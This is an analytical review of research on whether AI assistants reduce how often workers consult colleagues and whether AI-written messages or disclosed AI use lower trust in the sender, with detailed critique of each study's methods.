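People who think AI weakens working relationships, people who think it strengthens them, and people who think it depends on use give different answers to these factual questions:

- Do people with AI ask their colleagues less often, and does AI take over mainly quick requests or also the questions from which people learn?
- How much of the time AI saves do people spend with colleagues?
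- Are people still more worth consulting once everyone in the company has the same AI?
- When overloaded experts get fewer requests, do newcomers lose contact they need?
- Can norms, visibility and incentives turn a harmful effect into a helpful one, or only make it smaller?
- Does any harm fade as people get used to AI, as it did with the internet, or grow over several years?

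## Whether people who can ask AI ask their colleagues less

The evidence so far suggests that people take many quick questions to AI instead of to colleagues. But there is no good evidence that people with AI have less contact with colleagues overall, and in one randomised trial they gained contacts. Existing studies measure what people say they would do, which questions they remember taking to AI, how long they spend on email and in meetings, and how many colleagues they exchange knowledge with. The most direct test would be to give AI to some teams and not to others, then count how often people ask each other for help. Two researchers from Georgetown and Oxford registered such a trial in June 2026.

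### Wanting a colleague's feedback

The clearest sign that people who can ask AI ask their coworkers less comes from the vignette study by Chow and colleagues. They recruited 248 full-time US knowledge workers through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant read ten short scenes about a presentation due the same day. "You" used AI for a task in eight of the scenes and did a task without it in the other two. The tasks were brainstorming, checking a piece of work, searching for information and seeking reassurance about one's view.

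After each scene, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they would value, seek and act on a particular colleague's feedback on the task. The help-seeking score was the average of these three answers. A second score, for felt connection, combined answers about how comfortable they would be involving the colleague and whether they would rather work without him. The researchers also asked about expressing frustration to the colleague, but dropped that question because the answers did not fit well with the others.

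With AI, help-seeking was 0.24 points lower and felt connection was 0.25 points lower. A fall of 0.24 is equivalent to about one answer in four dropping by a point while the rest stay the same. Help-seeking fell by 0.41 for brainstorming and 0.26 for checking work. It fell by only 0.17 for reassurance and 0.12 for search, and neither of these smaller falls was statistically significant. The fall for reassurance would have been significant without the correction for the number of comparisons, which raised its p-value from 0.014 to 0.219.

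This order may surprise anyone who expects AI to replace colleagues mainly as a source of facts. One participant thought AI would produce better ideas than coworkers. Chow and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to judge whether a set of ideas is good enough, so a polished list from AI may seem sufficient. For search, AI has fewer requests to replace if people already hesitate to ask colleagues. Search had the lowest help-seeking scores overall, and some participants said they would rather not bother colleagues with facts they could find themselves.

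But the study doesn't measure the simplest kind of displacement, which is asking AI instead of a colleague. In every scene the person has already done the task, with AI or alone, before considering a colleague's feedback. If a new employee got a budget code from a chatbot instead of from the person at the next desk, that missed conversation would come before the first rating. The small fall for search therefore doesn't show that people still ask colleagues such questions. The study measures whether using AI also reduces the wish for contact afterwards, so the total loss of contact could be larger.

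The choice of participants may have made the fall look bigger than it would be across a whole workforce. Chow and colleagues accepted only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week, did not distrust it, and worked with two or more colleagues on a typical day. Workers who distrust AI would probably still want someone to check its output. But colleagues could see the AI use in half of the AI scenes, which made the fall smaller. It could be larger in offices where people use AI privately.

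The order of the scenes is another weakness. The first scene never involved AI, and the second always did. Help-seeking scores fell by about 0.009 with each scene, perhaps because people got tired. Scenes without AI came about two places earlier on average, so this decline would explain only about 0.02 of the 0.24 difference, and the researchers adjusted for it. But that adjustment can't remove effects specific to the first scene. People may rate generously before they have anything to compare with, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected, because they had just read an introduction to the imaginary company's AI tool. The other scene without AI appeared at a random later point, so comparing only that scene with the AI scenes would be a simple check.

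Chow and colleagues cite some evidence on real behaviour that supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues surveyed service employees in China and found that those who worked more with AI sought less help, apparently because they felt they already had what they needed to do the job. However, people who need little help may also adopt AI more readily. In other studies, students with access to generative AI asked classmates and teachers for help less often, but students and employees ask different people for help, and for different reasons.

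### Questions that now go to AI

Staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe asking AI instead of colleagues, a direct form of displacement that the vignettes did not cover. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Many interviewees now went to Claude first with questions they would once have asked a colleague. One said they took 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude. Another said they depended on their team 80% less than before, but called the remaining 20% crucial.

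Yet about half reported that collaboration in their team had not changed. One engineer still met people, shared context and chose directions with them. Others had less contact with colleagues, and one worked far more with Claude than with any colleague. Some were glad not to take up other people's time, but others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" when they brought someone a question, which suggests that Thomas Weinandy's annoyance at unnecessary questions is not unusual.

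These accounts are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the share of questions that go to colleagues from the number. The person who sent 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude also said they now asked far more questions in general. Suppose an engineer used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 50 questions a week in all. If 80% go to Claude, her colleagues still get 10. If 90% go to Claude, they get 5. So she can send most of her questions to AI without asking her colleagues less.

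The word "collaboration" may also obscure some of the change, because an engineer who hears it probably thinks of planning and reviewing work together, not of asking where a file is. Anthropic describes Claude as a filter that handles routine questions and leaves colleagues the ones that need more context or judgement. One employee said that a cycle of building, scheduling meetings and revising that used to take a couple of weeks could now take a couple of hours, with colleagues in the room giving feedback. That employee may have fewer meetings but get more out of them.

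The study is a limited guide to other workplaces. Anthropic's staff help build the product, get new versions early and work in a field where AI is unusually useful. About half of the respondents answered a general invitation on the company's internal message channels, and the rest were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was the respondent's name, so the answers were not anonymous.

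Employees who know their employer will read their answers may exaggerate how much its product helps them. They have less reason to invent complaints, so their reports of less contact with colleagues and less mentoring deserve some weight. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much contact would have changed anyway. The most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Later models can answer more of the questions that staff then saved for each other, so the same interviews might produce different results today.

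### Email and meetings

People asked about their contact with colleagues have to rely on memory. Microsoft's software records some of that contact automatically, and Dillon and colleagues used those records in a randomised trial of workers at 66 firms, mostly in the United States and Europe. Some of the workers were given Microsoft's AI tool, Copilot, between September 2023 and April 2024, depending on the firm.

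Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, including people who hardly used it, and by 3.6 hours for regular users. But people still replied to about 14 email conversations a week and spent about 5 hours in scheduled meetings. At the 95% confidence level, the estimates rule out falls of more than about a minute a week in average meeting time and about 3% in the number of conversations answered.

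Copilot made email faster without reducing the number of people who got a reply. There is also little evidence that people spent the time they saved with their colleagues, since time in meetings barely rose. Regular users gained almost 4 hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, meaning stretches of at least half an hour in the working day without email. However, this measure would also count half an hour spent talking at a colleague's desk. Anthropic could not tell from its survey what staff did with the time they saved either.

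In the email records, workers with Copilot opened about 7 fewer emails a week, out of 158, probably because they read its summaries instead. Their colleagues still wrote to them and got as many replies, but the workers sometimes saw only the AI's version of a message, so some direct contact had become AI-mediated communication.

The trial's larger gap is that it did not measure chat messages, unscheduled calls or conversations in person, which are the usual ways to ask a colleague a quick question. Copilot could have replaced many such questions without changing the results. Dillon and colleagues' finding and the accounts of Anthropic's staff don't contradict each other, because they are mostly about different kinds of contact.

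Dillon and colleagues think that people changed what they could change alone. A worker can decide by herself to read email differently, but she can't shorten a weekly meeting unless her coworkers agree. Few of those coworkers had Copilot. For half of the participants, less than about 12% of their closest coworkers had a licence. The researchers found no clear difference between people above and below that level, but even in the higher group, an average of only 37% of coworkers had one. The trial is good evidence about what happens when one person gets AI and the rest of the team carries on as before. A team in which everyone had it might change more, for example by dropping the weekly meeting.

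A survey of software developers also finds little change in meetings and email. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 415 developers contacted through 56 open-source communities. Developers who often used AI had the same median score for communication and collaboration as those who used it less, and that score was in the range that meant no change.

The score is a poor measure of whether AI replaced questions to colleagues, though. It combined four items: the number of meetings, the time spent in them, the number of work emails written and the time spent answering email. Since the survey was about productivity, fewer meetings and less time answering email counted as improvements, while writing fewer emails counted as a decline. For a developer who had less contact of every kind, the items would partly cancel out. None of the items was about asking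 a colleague for help. Also, 82% of the respondents had more than five years' experience, so many probably asked few basic questions even before they had AI.

### Gaining contacts

In the trial at the European technology services firm, employees with an AI assistant became more central in the firm's networks, which is the result hardest to fit with displacement. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* also reports more frequent knowledge exchange. According to HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a secondary account, employees with the assistant gained about 7.8 collaboration links, compared with 1.1 for the others, and 5.2 knowledge-sharing links, compared with 0.8.

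If those figures are right, the effect is very large for three months. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and could search the firm's customer histories, product specifications and past communications. Employees with the assistant approached more people, and more people approached them.

The interpretation of this result depends on how the researchers measured a link. HCL Review mentions a survey response rate above 95%, which suggests, but does not prove, that employees reported their contacts in a questionnaire. Managers had backed the assistant and employees had been trained to use it, so those who took part may have tried harder to recall the people they worked with. Better recall is a less convincing explanation for the rise in colleagues approaching them if those colleagues reported the contact themselves. The training might also have introduced people to each other. Dillon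 and colleagues saw a brief rise in large meetings just after workers received Copilot, and thought training sessions were the likely cause.

It is also unclear whether the researchers randomised teams or individuals. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, the earlier version, describes assigning 42 teams to have the assistant or not. The revision describes assigning members of 42 teams, which could mean that they randomised individuals or could be a looser description of assigning whole teams.

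If whole teams were randomised, the result is a better guide to what happens when everyone gets AI, because the people given AI had teammates who had it too. But the result is also less certain than a sample of 316 employees would suggest, because people in the same team tend to have similar amounts of contact. Teams had seven or eight members on average. If a tenth of the variation in contact was between teams, the 316 employees would give about as much information as 190 people from separate teams, and if it was three tenths, about as much as 110.

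If the study randomised individuals, the statistical evidence is stronger but harder to interpret, because people with the assistant would have worked in the same teams as people without it. They may have become more central only because they could look things up for teammates who lacked it.

Employees with the assistant may also have gained contacts because they handled more projects, each of which probably involved some new people. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sales staff gained most in projects while the technical support staff gained most as sources of knowledge. AI may not be able to solve customers' technical problems from old documents, in which case colleagues would still need a specialist, and AI might help them find one.

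In *When AI Joins the Team!*, a survey of 152 software professionals who used AI tools, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) also found that those who had adopted AI more fully reported more exchanges in which they sought or shared expertise. The researchers drew on the idea of a transactive memory system, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. People keep this knowledge up to date by consulting each other, so it could decay if they all consulted AI instead. More exchanges of expertise went with fewer signs of trouble in the team, such as knowledge that only one or two people had. AI adoption was unrelated to how often developers interacted to coordinate work.

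Annunziata and colleagues conclude that AI can complement asking a colleague. Their data fit that view, but another explanation is that developers who are keen to learn may both try new tools and consult more people. Everyone in the survey used AI, so it can't show how they compare with non-users. Developers also reported on their own teams, and those who are happy with their team and tools may rate both generously.

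Tang and colleagues found that employees who used AI frequently were lonelier but helped their colleagues more. These employees also slept worse and drank more alcohol, according to Chow and colleagues' summary of the research. Their loneliness suggests that the extra helping did not fully replace what they were missing.

If everyone on a team asks each other for less help because they have AI, but they also help each other more, the extra help must be unrequested. An engineer might stop at a colleague's desk to ask how a project is going and stay to fix a problem. This could build a relationship just as well as a request would, and it spares the colleague the embarrassment of asking. But the engineer has to notice the problem, which is harder when her colleague has been discussing it only with a chatbot. If only part of the team uses AI, the users can give the extra help to colleagues who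 still come to them with questions.

### How the results could all be true

Before she had AI, a hypothetical employee asked three teammates a total of 12 quick questions a week, by chat or in person. She also replied to 14 email conversations and spent 5 hours in scheduled meetings. Now she asks 60 questions a week, 54 of them to AI. She takes two quick questions to two of her teammates and four harder ones to four people in other departments, whose names the AI found in old project files. Her email and meetings haven't changed.

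The different results could describe the same worker. In an interview, she would say that 90% of her questions go to AI. A count of her questions to colleagues would show that they had fallen by half, while Microsoft's records would show no change in her meetings or email replies. A questionnaire about whom she consults would show six colleagues instead of three.

Only one of them fits her badly. The employees at the technology services firm exchanged knowledge more often and with more people. She would report the same only if she didn't count her quick questions as exchanging knowledge. She may well not, because few people would use that phrase for asking about a budget code. But employees at that firm may also really have asked each other more.

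Whether her new pattern is better depends on which ties matter most. By Granovetter's reasoning, four contacts in other departments could be more useful to the firm than ten quick questions to teammates, because those contacts may bring news that nobody in her team has. But she now asks her teammates only two questions a week. If relationships in a team grow out of small favours, hers will grow more slowly, even though a count of her contacts would look good.

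Some of the differences may come from the kind of AI tool. An assistant that searches a firm's records can lead its user to a colleague, while a general chatbot usually just gives an answer. Chow and colleagues tested part of this idea by varying whether the AI in their scenarios had access to the company's documents and past projects. This made no overall difference to whether people wanted a colleague's help. But the scenarios described the tool in only a few sentences, so people may not have imagined that it would lead them to someone they had never met.

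The studies also come from different stages in the spread of AI. Most workers in the Copilot trial used an early tool that few of their colleagues had. Anthropic's staff used much more capable models two years later, in a company where asking Claude questions had become normal. These results would fit a gradual process in which people first speed up their own work, then ask each other less as AI improves and everyone gets access to it. Chow and colleagues expect help-seeking to fall further as AI gets better. But Anthropic differs from the 66 firms in so many ways that comparing them is weak evidence of a trend.

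The kind of question probably matters more than any of this. At Anthropic, people mostly moved routine questions to AI and still asked colleagues the ones that needed their context. The vignettes show a larger effect on brainstorming than on search. That seems to contradict the Anthropic finding, but the vignettes measured whether people wanted feedback after the work was done. A person may ask AI for a fact instead of asking a colleague, and also feel less need to discuss her ideas once AI has given her a list. Both would reduce contact. Losing the discussion would probably harm the work more, while losing the quick question matters mainly if ties between colleagues depend on small requests.

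These studies give more support to the claim that AI takes over routine requests than to the claim that it reduces contact overall. The accounts from Anthropic are direct, but they come from one unusual company. The Copilot trial is strong evidence that giving AI to individuals does not quickly reduce scheduled meetings or email replies. The gain in contacts comes from a single trial, and its size is hard to judge without knowing whom the researchers randomised and how they measured ties. People who fear a loss of trust can still point out that routine requests are the ones they worry about.

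### Counting the questions

The trial from Georgetown and Oxford would count what the other studies left out. In *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, De Stefano and Oseguera (2026) plan to hire 330 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork. 110 will work alone and 220 in pairs, and half of the solo workers and half of the pairs will have AI. Each freelancer can also consult a supervisor who has information about the firm needed for the task.

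All the workers will do a real task on a platform that records every message and every use of AI. The researchers will count how often each worker starts a consultation with a teammate or the supervisor. They will also note whether each consultation comes before or after the worker has drafted her own part, and whether it is about something routine. If AI mainly displaces quick questions, routine consultations should fall while the others hold steady or increase. If people with AI prefer to work out their ideas alone first, consultations should come later, even if there are just as many.

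Either both members of a pair have AI or neither does, so a change in one person's questions won't distort the comparison between the groups. AI may not have the information that only the supervisor holds, so people who need it still have a reason to ask her. If people with AI still consult her less, they might be guessing or relying on an answer that only looks complete. The researchers will also pay some pairs a bonus based on experts' ratings of the work and others a bonus based on their partner's evaluation. This should show whether people with AI keep consulting each other when they are rewarded for being a good partner.

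The registry entry from 23 June 2026 lists the trial as in development. The plan was to run the experiment from 22 July to 30 November and finish in February 2027, so results are unlikely before then.

If De Stefano and Oseguera's trial finds no difference, that would not show that AI has no effect on consultations. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, a measure of size relative to how much people vary. The fall of 0.24 points in the vignette study is about 0.33 standard deviations, based on how much ratings varied in its pilot. If AI had an effect of that size on consultations, the trial would miss it more than a third of the time. It would be much more likely to detect an effect as large as the fall for brainstorming.

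Unlike colleagues who share an office, freelancers who meet for one project also have no history together and may never work together again, so they have little reason to ask a question for the sake of the relationship. They may also worry more about looking incompetent, since future clients can see their ratings on Upwork. And a freelancer with one teammate and one supervisor can't discover a useful stranger in another department, as employees at the technology services firm may have done.

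## Whether AI-written messages lower trust in the sender

The effect of an AI-written message on trust in the sender depends largely on whether readers know or suspect that AI was used. Readers who don't think about AI tend to trust the sender as much as before, or slightly more. Readers who suspect AI, or learn of it from a label, usually think less of the sender, especially when AI wrote most of a message that they expected to be personal. Most of this evidence comes from people judging strangers or imaginary colleagues on a single message, so it is weak evidence about colleagues who have known each other for years.

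People often confuse three effects of AI on trust. AI changes the words of a message, which affects even readers who never think about AI. Suspecting that a sender used AI changes how readers see her, whether or not she did. Disclosing AI use removes the doubt and has its own effects. A manager who drafts an email with AI could gain trust through better wording and lose it when her team finds out, so a study of only one effect can't show how trust changes overall.

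### The cost of a thank-you note

Signalling theory makes the worry that AI removes evidence of effort more precise. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, suggest that people treat a message written without help as an "honest signal", which they can rely on because it takes effort to write.

In a hypothetical example, an employee can send a colleague a sincere thank-you note after a hard project, and being believed is worth 10 units of effort to her. If she cares about the colleague, the note takes 4 units to write because she already knows what she wants to say. An indifferent employee values being believed just as much, but he would need 12 units to work out what the colleague did and find something convincing to say about it. The caring employee gains 6 by writing and the indifferent one would lose 2, so only caring employees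 write. A reader who began at even odds on whether the employee cares can therefore be sure that anyone who sends a note does.

AI then reduces the effort of writing to 1 for both employees. Both now write, so a reader who started out thinking the sender equally likely to be caring or indifferent can no longer tell which from the note. If being half believed is worth 5, each sender gains 4, and neither will risk staying silent if the reader would take silence for indifference. The caring employee used to gain 6, so she is worse off even though her note takes less effort, while the indifferent employee is better off.

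This depends on the gap between the two costs, not on the wording, and some notes may preserve that gap. If a convincing note had to mention things only an attentive colleague would notice, it might still cost the indifferent employee 11 even with AI's help, and he wouldn't write it.

### Suspected senders

Readers usually don't know who used AI. Suppose 100 caring and 100 indifferent employees owe someone thanks, and a fifth of each group has AI. All the caring employees write a note, but the indifferent ones write only if they have AI. If nobody had AI, only the caring employees would write, and a reader could be certain that the sender cares. Now 20 of the 120 notes come from indifferent employees, so the reader should be only about 83% sure. The 80 caring employees who wrote their own notes lose as much credit as the 20 caring ones who used AI.

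In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Jakesch and colleagues studied suspicion of AI writing in Airbnb host profiles. People who saw a mixture of profiles reported less trust in the ones they suspected AI had written, according to *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026). Jakesch and colleagues called this the "Replicant Effect". According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in marketplace reviews, the penalty arises when readers think that some of the texts come from AI and some do not.

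The signalling account explains only part of this penalty. On that account, readers who knew that AI had written every profile should trust all of them less, because none would be evidence of effort. But the penalty depends on the mix of AI-written and human-written profiles, which suggests that readers also compare people and have less trust in anyone who seems to have taken a shortcut that others didn't.

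In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) separated suspicion of AI use from actual use. They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue in a messaging app for about seven minutes, and randomly chose who could use smart replies. People couldn't see whether their partner had them. Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages, and people who had them sent about 10% more messages per minute.

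When partners used more smart replies, people rated them as more cooperative, felt closer to them and wrote more positive messages themselves. But people who believed their partner was using smart replies rated the partner as less cooperative and felt less close to them. These beliefs were only weakly related to actual use (r = 0.22), which accounted for about 5% of the variation in what people believed.

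Actual use of the tool probably caused the benefit, because access to it was assigned at random. It is less certain that suspicion caused the harm, because Hohenstein and colleagues didn't vary suspicion. Someone might have disliked a partner's curt replies first and then concluded that a machine was writing them.

In a second experiment with 291 pairs, the researchers varied the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions did. Google's standard suggestions, on average, made conversations no more positive than having no suggestions. A company's choice of tool can therefore affect the tone of its employees' conversations, because that tone depends on what the tool suggests.

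### Better words, more trust

Current models can write a whole message, not just the few words of a smart reply. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how this longer AI-written text affects readers who aren't thinking about AI. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. AI also wrote a paragraph for each of them, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants left 77% of the AI paragraphs unchanged and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

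Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without hearing anything about AI. On scales from 0 to 100, AI made the text seem 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and made the writer seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points friendlier. It also made opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme, which most writers said they didn't want. Warning a new group of writers about such changes did not make them edit more.

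The researchers then had 802 readers play the trust game, in which each could pass any part of 20p to the writer of a paragraph. Writers who had used AI received 1.56p more, about 8% of what readers had to give. The gain rose from 0.58p when AI had barely changed how the writer came across to 2.49p when it had changed this a lot. The experiment did not measure how far the writers deserved this trust.

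Writers who made a weak impression on their own gained most from AI. It raised the apparent confidence of writers near the bottom of the range by 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 points for those near the top. Average trust can therefore rise while readers become worse at telling people apart. The review *Human 2.0?* describes a similar pattern in a randomised trial where people replied to others who wanted emotional support. AI suggestions increased the empathy they expressed, particularly among those who had struggled to express any. That is good for a person in distress, but it makes it harder to tell which colleagues are good listeners.

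Röttger and colleagues studied political opinions written by strangers, but coworkers have other evidence about each other. A team that has heard an engineer give hesitant presentations may not be misled by a confident email from that engineer, and may even wonder who wrote it.

### Emails from the boss

For *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 full-time US professionals about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Each person saw one of eight scenarios, which varied in whether the email came from their supervisor or themselves and in how much AI contributed, from light editing to nearly all the writing. In *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, Dolan (2025) reports that over 80% considered the supervisor sincere when AI had helped a little, compared with about 40% when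 it had helped a lot. The share who considered the supervisor the author fell from 93% to 25% when AI did most of the writing and respondents couldn't see the supervisor's instructions to it.

Yet people didn't think the heavily assisted emails were any less effective, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI in this way. They were also more lenient about their own use than a supervisor's. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon attributes this to people assuming they would check an AI draft carefully themselves, but imagining that a manager didn't want to take the time.

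The study marked which passages AI had written, which managers rarely do. It also used a congratulation, a message meant mainly to show that someone cares. An earlier study of 887 working adults, Coman and Cardon's *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, found that people generally viewed AI-generated messages favourably, whether or not the AI use was disclosed. This is consistent with AI use lowering trust in the sender more than it lowers people's opinion of the text.

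Sahebi and colleagues also found that the amount of help matters at work. They showed 547 people a message in favour of remote work, either as a work email or as a social media post, and told them how the sender, "JT", had written it. Readers of the email rated JT's trustworthiness at 5.53 out of 7 when told he had written it alone, 5.38 when told AI had helped him, and 4.11 when told AI had written it without him. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant, but with about 90 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a drop of 0.3 points. For the social media post, even AI help lowered trust, from 5.59 to 4.80.

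The version in which AI wrote everything was extreme, because readers learned that JT had given it no help or oversight. Most people who send an AI draft have at least told the AI what they want and read the result, so the trust they lose probably falls between the losses in the two AI conditions.

### Apologies and accusations

Readers may give AI-assisted kindness a low rating because they take the use of AI as a sign that the sender is cold, or because they give the kind words less weight. Khadpe and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by including unkind messages. If using AI makes a sender look cold, it should do so whether he is apologising or blaming someone. If it only makes his words count for less, an AI-assisted accusation should do him less harm than one he wrote alone.

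The 399 participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John and then getting a message from him. In the first study, they rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write the message, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the warm rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence either way. Someone who answered 6 for warm and 2 for cold would give the message 0.75, which was also the average for an apology without a label. A label stating that AI had helped to write the message lowered the apology's average to 0.50. The same label raised the average for an accusation from 0.39 to 0.50, though this change was not statistically significant by itself.

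In the second study, people rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The label lowered his score from 5.59 to 4.76 when he gave thanks and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised. It made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed someone. With about 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a half-point drop for these unkind messages, but the label's effect clearly differed between kind and unkind messages.

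This is good evidence that the signalling account holds for warmth. It also means AI could protect a working relationship when someone has to send an unpleasant message, because the recipient blames the sender less for the words. But the label lowered ratings of John's competence on average, from 4.70 to 4.09, with no clear difference between kinds of message. When the researchers asked people why he had used AI, about half of the reasons they gave were that he needed help finding the right words, and very few were that he didn't care.

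### Judging colleagues who use AI

AI use seems to make people look less competent. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, found the same in four experiments with 4,439 participants. In one, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups, according to Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. The signalling account alone can't explain why AI's help looked worse than a coworker's, because a coworker's help also makes good work weaker evidence of the employee's own ability.

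The penalty depended on the task and the person judging. It disappeared when the work was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. In a hiring experiment, managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who were frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. Reif points out that participants were reporting first impressions of strangers. She doesn't know what would happen to someone with a long reputation for hard work.

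Even people who work with computers all day penalise AI use. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), engineers who reviewed identical code rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. By contrast, the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticise AI use much less for writing code than for social tasks. The two results may concern different kinds of trust. Using AI to write code might make an engineer look less able but no less caring, while using it to write an apology might make them look both less able and less caring.

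Such judgements could reduce cooperation as well as trust. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that employees gave less help to coworkers who worked with AI because they saw those colleagues as dependent on it. The study links this to competitive workplaces, where people may resent a colleague's advantage, so a team with shared goals might react differently.

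### The price of honesty

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), and in every one, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students in these experiments trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20% less.

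Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its work. This is harder to reconcile with the results for lightly edited emails. Volunteering such a detail may have drawn attention to something readers would otherwise have ignored. But trust also fell in the experiments when disclosure was mandatory and when people already knew that AI was involved, so the surprise of a voluntary disclosure can't be the whole cause.

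In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann traced the loss of trust to three impressions. After a worker disclosed using AI, people saw the work as done in a less typical way, the worker as less committed, and the result as less authentic.

Hiding AI use is risky, because trust fell further when someone else exposed it than when the sender disclosed it. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24. A sender who cares only about how much others trust her should then stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. A company that asks its staff to disclose AI use is therefore asking them to accept a certain loss of trust instead of a larger but uncertain one, and some will hide their use.

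Participants in a study by Sahebi and colleagues rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7, yet trusted people less after learning that those people had used AI. The researchers call this a disclosure paradox. When asked how a disclosure would affect their view of a text, participants gave an average answer of 4.17, almost exactly neutral. These results may be less inconsistent than they look, because the question was about someone who used AI for help, and in work emails such help had done JT little harm.

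### Trust per minute

*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that AI-written messages can keep readers' trust. In two experiments, a total of 1,637 participants played a version of the trust game in which the second player first wrote a message to win the first player's trust. The first player then decided how many of 10 points, each worth 10 cents, to send. About half of the writers had an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences.

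In the first experiment, 602 readers each saw one message. Some learned that the writer had the AI tool, some that the writer didn't, and some only that the writer might have it. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how many points they sent or in how much they said they trusted the writer, though the difference in points was close to significant (p = 0.068).

In the second study, 493 readers each saw eight messages under different transparency policies. Some readers learned which writers had AI and others didn't. Separately, some writers expected readers to find out and others expected them not to. Neither what readers learned nor what writers expected made a meaningful difference to trust. Messages written without AI earned slightly more points, but AI use explained only about 1% of the variation, and readers' stated trust didn't differ.

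Writers with AI took less time, so they earned clearly more trust per minute. This was true even when they expected the reader to find out about the AI, which suggests that they didn't use the saved time to make the text sound less like AI. But faster writing raises this measure even if the reader's trust stays the same. A message that earns 6 points of trust scores 2 per minute if it took three minutes to write, and 3 per minute if it took two. Saving that minute is a real benefit for a routine request, but the reader of a thank-you note may care about the time the writer put into it.

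These results are compatible with the signalling account, because the messages were poor signals even without AI. Everyone knew that the writer wanted points, and a dishonest player could write a few friendly sentences almost as easily as an honest one, so AI could not make the messages much less informative. The experimenters also provided the tool, and people may be less inclined to blame someone for using what they were given.

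The readers differed from those in Röttger and colleagues' trust game, where nobody mentioned AI and AI-assisted writers received more money. Purcell and colleagues also used a different kind of AI, a tool based on GPT-3.5 that completed sentences, while Röttger and colleagues used 2025 models that wrote whole paragraphs. In both of Purcell and colleagues' experiments, messages with a larger share of AI text earned somewhat fewer points, but this pattern is unreliable because most writers had used AI for either almost nothing or almost everything. Players also met only once, so the studies can't show what happens when someone reads dozens of AI-assisted emails from the same colleague.

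### Workslop

AI can make a document look better than it is, and colleagues find that out when they try to use it. In September 2025, Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but is too thin to be useful. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% of the workers had received workslop in the previous month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least sometimes. BetterUp, the sponsor, is an online coaching platform (Fortune, 2025) and sells a service to companies with this kind of problem.

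BetterUp reports that 42% of those who had received workslop saw the sender as less trustworthy, and about half saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable. These figures don't show that AI was the cause, because workslop is by definition bad work, and people have always thought less of colleagues who send them bad work. To isolate the effect of AI, the survey would need to compare workslop with equally poor reports that colleagues wrote without it. The survey also relied on recipients to recognise AI, which the pairs in Hohenstein and colleagues' experiment did badly. In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, Collins (2025) counts the survey among those that produce striking headlines from weak methods.

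The survey is still a useful reminder that trust changes after the first reading. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI made paragraphs seem far more informative, but nobody had to rely on them afterwards. If an analyst's report seems thorough and her colleague then spends two hours repairing it, the colleague may lose more trust in her than the good wording earned. The colleague may also blame the company. Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes pressure on executives to make AI use mandatory.

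### Whether the penalty will fade

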